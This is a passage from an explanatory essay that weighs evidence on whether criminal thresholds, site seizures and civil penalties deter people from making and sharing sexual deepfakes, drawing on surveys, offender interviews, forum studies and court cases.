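| Twice as many victims report | 100 | 8 | 0.8 days |
| Police identify three in four suspects, not one in two | 75 | 6 | 0.6 days |
| The sentence doubles | 50 | 4 | 0.8 days |
| Courts convict everyone whom police identify | 50 | 50 | 5 days |

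A lower threshold, more reports and a longer sentence can each double the expected penalty. If Nagin is right, more reports would deter most, because only they increase the number of people caught. A threshold mostly matters after police have found a suspect. Even if every identified suspect went to prison, 950 of the 1,000 would go unpunished.

Defenders of lower thresholds reply, with good reason, that getting caught frightens people only if they may be punished. Under section 33, the old English offence, people like the student in case A could tell the police the truth with no chance of being charged, so the whole product was zero however many victims came forward. Dropping the motive requirement means they could be charged, which gives them a reason to fear getting caught.

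How much this matters depends on the offender. According to *Traces of Abuse* (2026), partners and former partners commit intimate image abuse most often, although friends, relatives, coworkers and strangers do too. A victim can usually name a former partner, and in a school everyone may know who posted the picture. If classmates reported 300 of 1,000 students who posted such pictures and police could identify them all, the ceiling would be 300 instead of 50, and the threshold could easily be the main limit. The main limit is identification for an anonymous poster and reporting for the man in case B.

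A lower threshold might also lead more victims to report, if they no longer have to prove that they suffered, but nobody seems to have measured this. Consent-based offences often carry shorter sentences. If charges doubled and the average sentence halved, the expected penalty would stay at 0.4 days, but the research on certainty suggests that the change would still deter more people.

Delay is a problem at every threshold. A charge for a sexual offence typically takes nine months or more, and a student may have left the school by then.

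### How many people do it, and who knows the law

Estimates of how many people make or share sexual fakes vary with the question asked. Umbach et al. (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 1.8% admitted some form of perpetration involving sexual deepfakes. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of over 7,000 people in Australia, the UK and the US in which 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, and 18% had deliberately viewed them. An earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK put the figure at around 8%, but it counted any digitally altered sexual image.

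Teenagers may be more likely to make fakes. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* reports that 8% of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 had made AI sexual content, including 11% of boys and 4% of girls. The share who made fakes of real people may be lower, since some of that content presumably showed invented people. But teenagers may not want to admit to making it, and some in follow-up focus groups thought the figures looked low.

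Even the lower figures imply that very few offenders face a court. If 3.2% of the UK's roughly 55 million adults had done this at some point, that would be nearly 1.8 million people. The 25 police forces in Refuge's data brought 233 charges for intimate image abuse of all kinds in the year to June 2025. The comparison is crude, since the first figure covers a lifetime and the second covers one year in part of the country, but no plausible correction would make punishment likely.

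The threat of punishment can deter people only if they have some idea that the law exists. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025 and found that only 14% were aware of the current legislation on deepfakes. Sharing a sexual fake without consent had by then been an offence for more than a year. Some of the other 86% would probably have guessed that this was illegal. But about a quarter of respondents thought it was legally and morally acceptable to view, make, share or sell such fakes, or felt neutral about it.

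Official summaries made the law no clearer. Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* gave two years as the maximum sentence for creating a fake, but the offence Parliament passed carries six months. The survey's sample matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and region, but Crest Advisory, the consultancy that ran it, told Ofcom that the design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population.

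### Interviews with offenders

Surveys reveal little about what offenders feared. In June 2024, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 10 Australians who had made and shared sexual deepfakes, along with 15 victims, for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*. The offenders said they did it out of curiosity about the technology, for their friends' approval and, less often, for revenge. Those who wanted to cause harm were all angry with a current or former partner or someone who had rejected them. Victims also described strangers who demanded money.

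None of the ten had faced legal consequences. One victim had threatened to go to the police but never did. Three of the victims interviewed had tried to report the abuse, and police took no action. Officers told one woman to change her phone number and another to delete the photo.

One man, whom the researchers call Eugene, put fake nudes of his former partner on three dating apps. He was angry and wanted revenge, but he was still careful not to be identified, as one would expect from Nagin's argument. He told the researchers he avoided using pictures "that could be traced to me". Another man, whom they call Idris, thought a fake was harmful if its maker acted maliciously and made it look real, and harmless if it was clearly a joke, which is much the same distinction that Section 33 made.

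The interviews are good evidence about the excuses offenders make. They are weak evidence about deterrence because ten volunteers cannot represent all offenders, and anyone the law had already deterred would not have qualified for the study.

### Did the Take It Down Act put anyone off?

Users of online forums knew about the American law and were mostly unimpressed. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, written between June and November 2025. In October a 4chan user asked whether the Act had led to any arrests, and another said no. The FBI had arrested James Strahler in June, but the users may not have heard of him. In August a British user wrote that sexual fakes of celebrities were still legal in the UK, although sharing them was already illegal.

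A few users did change their behaviour. Some said they shared material in groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they believed the law did not cover sharing there. The Act does not define "publish", which makes that belief more plausible. Medeiros and colleagues also point out that the Act covers people who post fakes and the platforms that host them, but not people who request them, advertise the tools or write the tutorials.

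The best attempt to measure the effect is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed about a week later. The researchers could not separate the effects of the two events, so they studied them together, using weekly data from November 2024 to September 2025 for 4chan and two other sites they did not name.

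They used synthetic control. For each section of a site that carried sexual fakes, they combined the site's other pornographic sections into a mixture, weighted to match the fakes section's activity before the House vote. The mixture represents what would have happened without the vote and the closure. The estimated effect is the difference in activity between the fakes section and the mixture afterwards.

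| Section | Average weekly gap after the vote | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more newly active contributors | Unlikely |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts, 11 more newly active contributors | Unlikely |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | Yes |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | Yes |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | 3,294 more posts | One chance in ten |

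To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation as though each comparison section had been the affected one. On Website A, the real gap stood out more than any of the 26 others. 4chan had only nine comparison sections, so the test could not show that the probability of a chance result was below one in ten. They also read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual fake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

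The law and the closure evidently did not reduce activity on these sites, but it is much less clear that they increased it. Posts on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before the vote. Image generators were improving throughout 2025, which would increase posts in the sections devoted to AI fakes but not in the comparison sections. Migration from MrDeepfakes is too small to explain the rise. That site had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier in its last year, most of the growth probably came from elsewhere.

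Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence still. Umbach and colleagues found that people in countries with specific laws still reported committing this abuse, and concluded that the laws were inadequate to deter it. But some people break any law, so continued offending does not show that a law has no effect. To show that, researchers would need to know how many offenders there would be without the law. Countries without such a law may not be a reliable guide, because countries with a serious problem may be the first to legislate.

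No published study seems to have isolated the effect of an intent or harm threshold on behaviour. The Take It Down Act created an offence instead of changing a threshold, and England's reform changed two things at once. Australia may offer a better test because its states have different consent rules and broadly similar access to the tools, but someone would have to run the same survey in each state before and after a change in the law.

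### Closing the sites

Prosecutors can also target the sites, which are far fewer than their users. Reports disagree about why MrDeepfakes closed. The site said a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service, and some coverage linked this to the Act. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) connects the closure to an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018.

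The seizures of 2026 were more deliberate. In June the US Justice Department seized the web addresses of CFAKE and a related site. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), Italian police had raised the alarm, and French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice accused of helping to run CFAKE. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million monthly views.

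In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 websites that sold or published sexual fakes of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). District Attorney Alvin Bragg relied on a 2023 New York law and said his office could act against any site accessible from Manhattan. The office said people were under investigation but announced no arrests. In October the FBI and French police took down two more sites and arrested a 25-year-old man in France, according to CyberScoop's *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (2026). Those sites mainly sold child sexual abuse material, some of it made with AI.

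Seizing an address makes a site hard to find but leaves the files on its servers. In the October case the FBI served its warrant on VeriSign, a Virginia company that controls the registry for those addresses. Website A uses several addresses, changes its technical providers and seems to have its infrastructure in Belize, so it would probably stay online after a similar seizure. The Manhattan office evidently expects some sites to return, since it says it will watch for them under new names. Arresting an administrator is harder to undo, and a seized list of accounts could help police identify uploaders.

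There are no published measurements yet of where users went after the 2026 seizures. Earlier cases suggest that many move elsewhere or wait. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that users of the harassment forum Kiwi Farms moved quickly to Telegram after internet companies cut the forum off in 2022, then went back once it returned. After the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large advertising sites closed, and within months advertisements had increased on offshore sites, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite.

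The seizures have also concentrated on fakes of celebrities, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) concludes that non-celebrities are now the main targets, based on 24,105 items posted to 4chan's Adult Requests board over 41 days. Most of the fakes came from open-weight models, which remain available after a site is seized. But a small group of active users supplied a disproportionate share. If police identified a few of them, that might increase the certainty of being caught more than seizing another web address would, at least until others took their place.

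### Civil penalties

Civil cases don't require a criminal charge or conviction, and they need less proof. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, brought a civil case against Anthony Rotondo, who had posted sexual deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes. Australian law lets the regulator seek a penalty from anyone who posts an intimate image, real or altered, without consent. The regulator does not have to prove a motive or any harm, although a judge can consider both when setting the penalty.

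In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo*, the Federal Court ordered Rotondo to pay A$343,500 plus costs in September 2025. He had dismissed the regulator's removal notice, saying he did not live in Australia, and a court had already found him in contempt for breaking its orders. The penalty came almost two years after the regulator began the case in October 2023, and by then MrDeepfakes had closed. The case shows that a low threshold makes it easier to punish someone once he is known, but Rotondo's conduct during the case suggests that it does not always make him stop. The size of the penalty may still deter others.

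The American proposal relies on victims to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would let a person depicted in a sexual digital forgery sue anyone who knowingly shared it and who knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person had not consented. The claimant would not have to prove intent to harm. Nor would they have to prove the monetary value of the injury, because the bill sets fixed damages of US$150,000, or US$250,000 where the fake is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but it lapsed without a House vote. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026. No House vote seems to have been widely reported since, and the bill will lapse again if the House does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

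In the earlier example, if 4 of the 50 identified sharers lost a suit for US$150,000, the expected cost would be US$600 for each of the 1,000. Many people would fear that cost more than ten hours in prison. But a student or an unemployed man may have no assets, and few lawyers will pursue a defendant who cannot pay. A regulator can at least demand account details and bear the cost, which makes the Australian model more useful to a victim who has no money and cannot identify the person responsible.

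### Learning from the law what is wrong

Supporters of wider offences often argue that a law is worth having even if courts rarely use it, because people judge what is acceptable partly by what is illegal. Flynn and colleagues make this case for criminalising creation, threats and possession, and their interviews give it some support. Several offenders knew that sexual fakes could hurt people but thought their own did not, because they were a joke or because the woman had once posted nudes herself. Similarly, 92% of the people whom Desroches and colleagues surveyed agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, yet most thought that having a phone stolen was worse.

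Most people therefore already know that sexual fakes can do harm. They may not realise that fakes made as a joke can do harm too, and a consent-based offence makes that clearer than one that excuses people who were joking. Even without a prosecution, the rule also gives teachers a simple message for a class and gives a friend in the group chat a reason to object.

One weakness of this argument is that people cannot learn from a law they have never heard of, and most of those surveyed did not know about this one. Another is that rare enforcement may teach people that the offence is not serious, including a woman whom police tell to delete the photo and the man who sent it. The forum user who asked about arrests was also looking for evidence of how seriously the offence is treated.

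These weaknesses are more a reason to publicise and enforce a consent-based law than to keep a motive requirement, which nobody seems to credit with improving attitudes. But the benefit is a guess until someone measures it. The April 2025 survey would be a reasonable baseline, because England's offence of creating a fake came into force ten months later. Nobody seems to have asked the same questions again.
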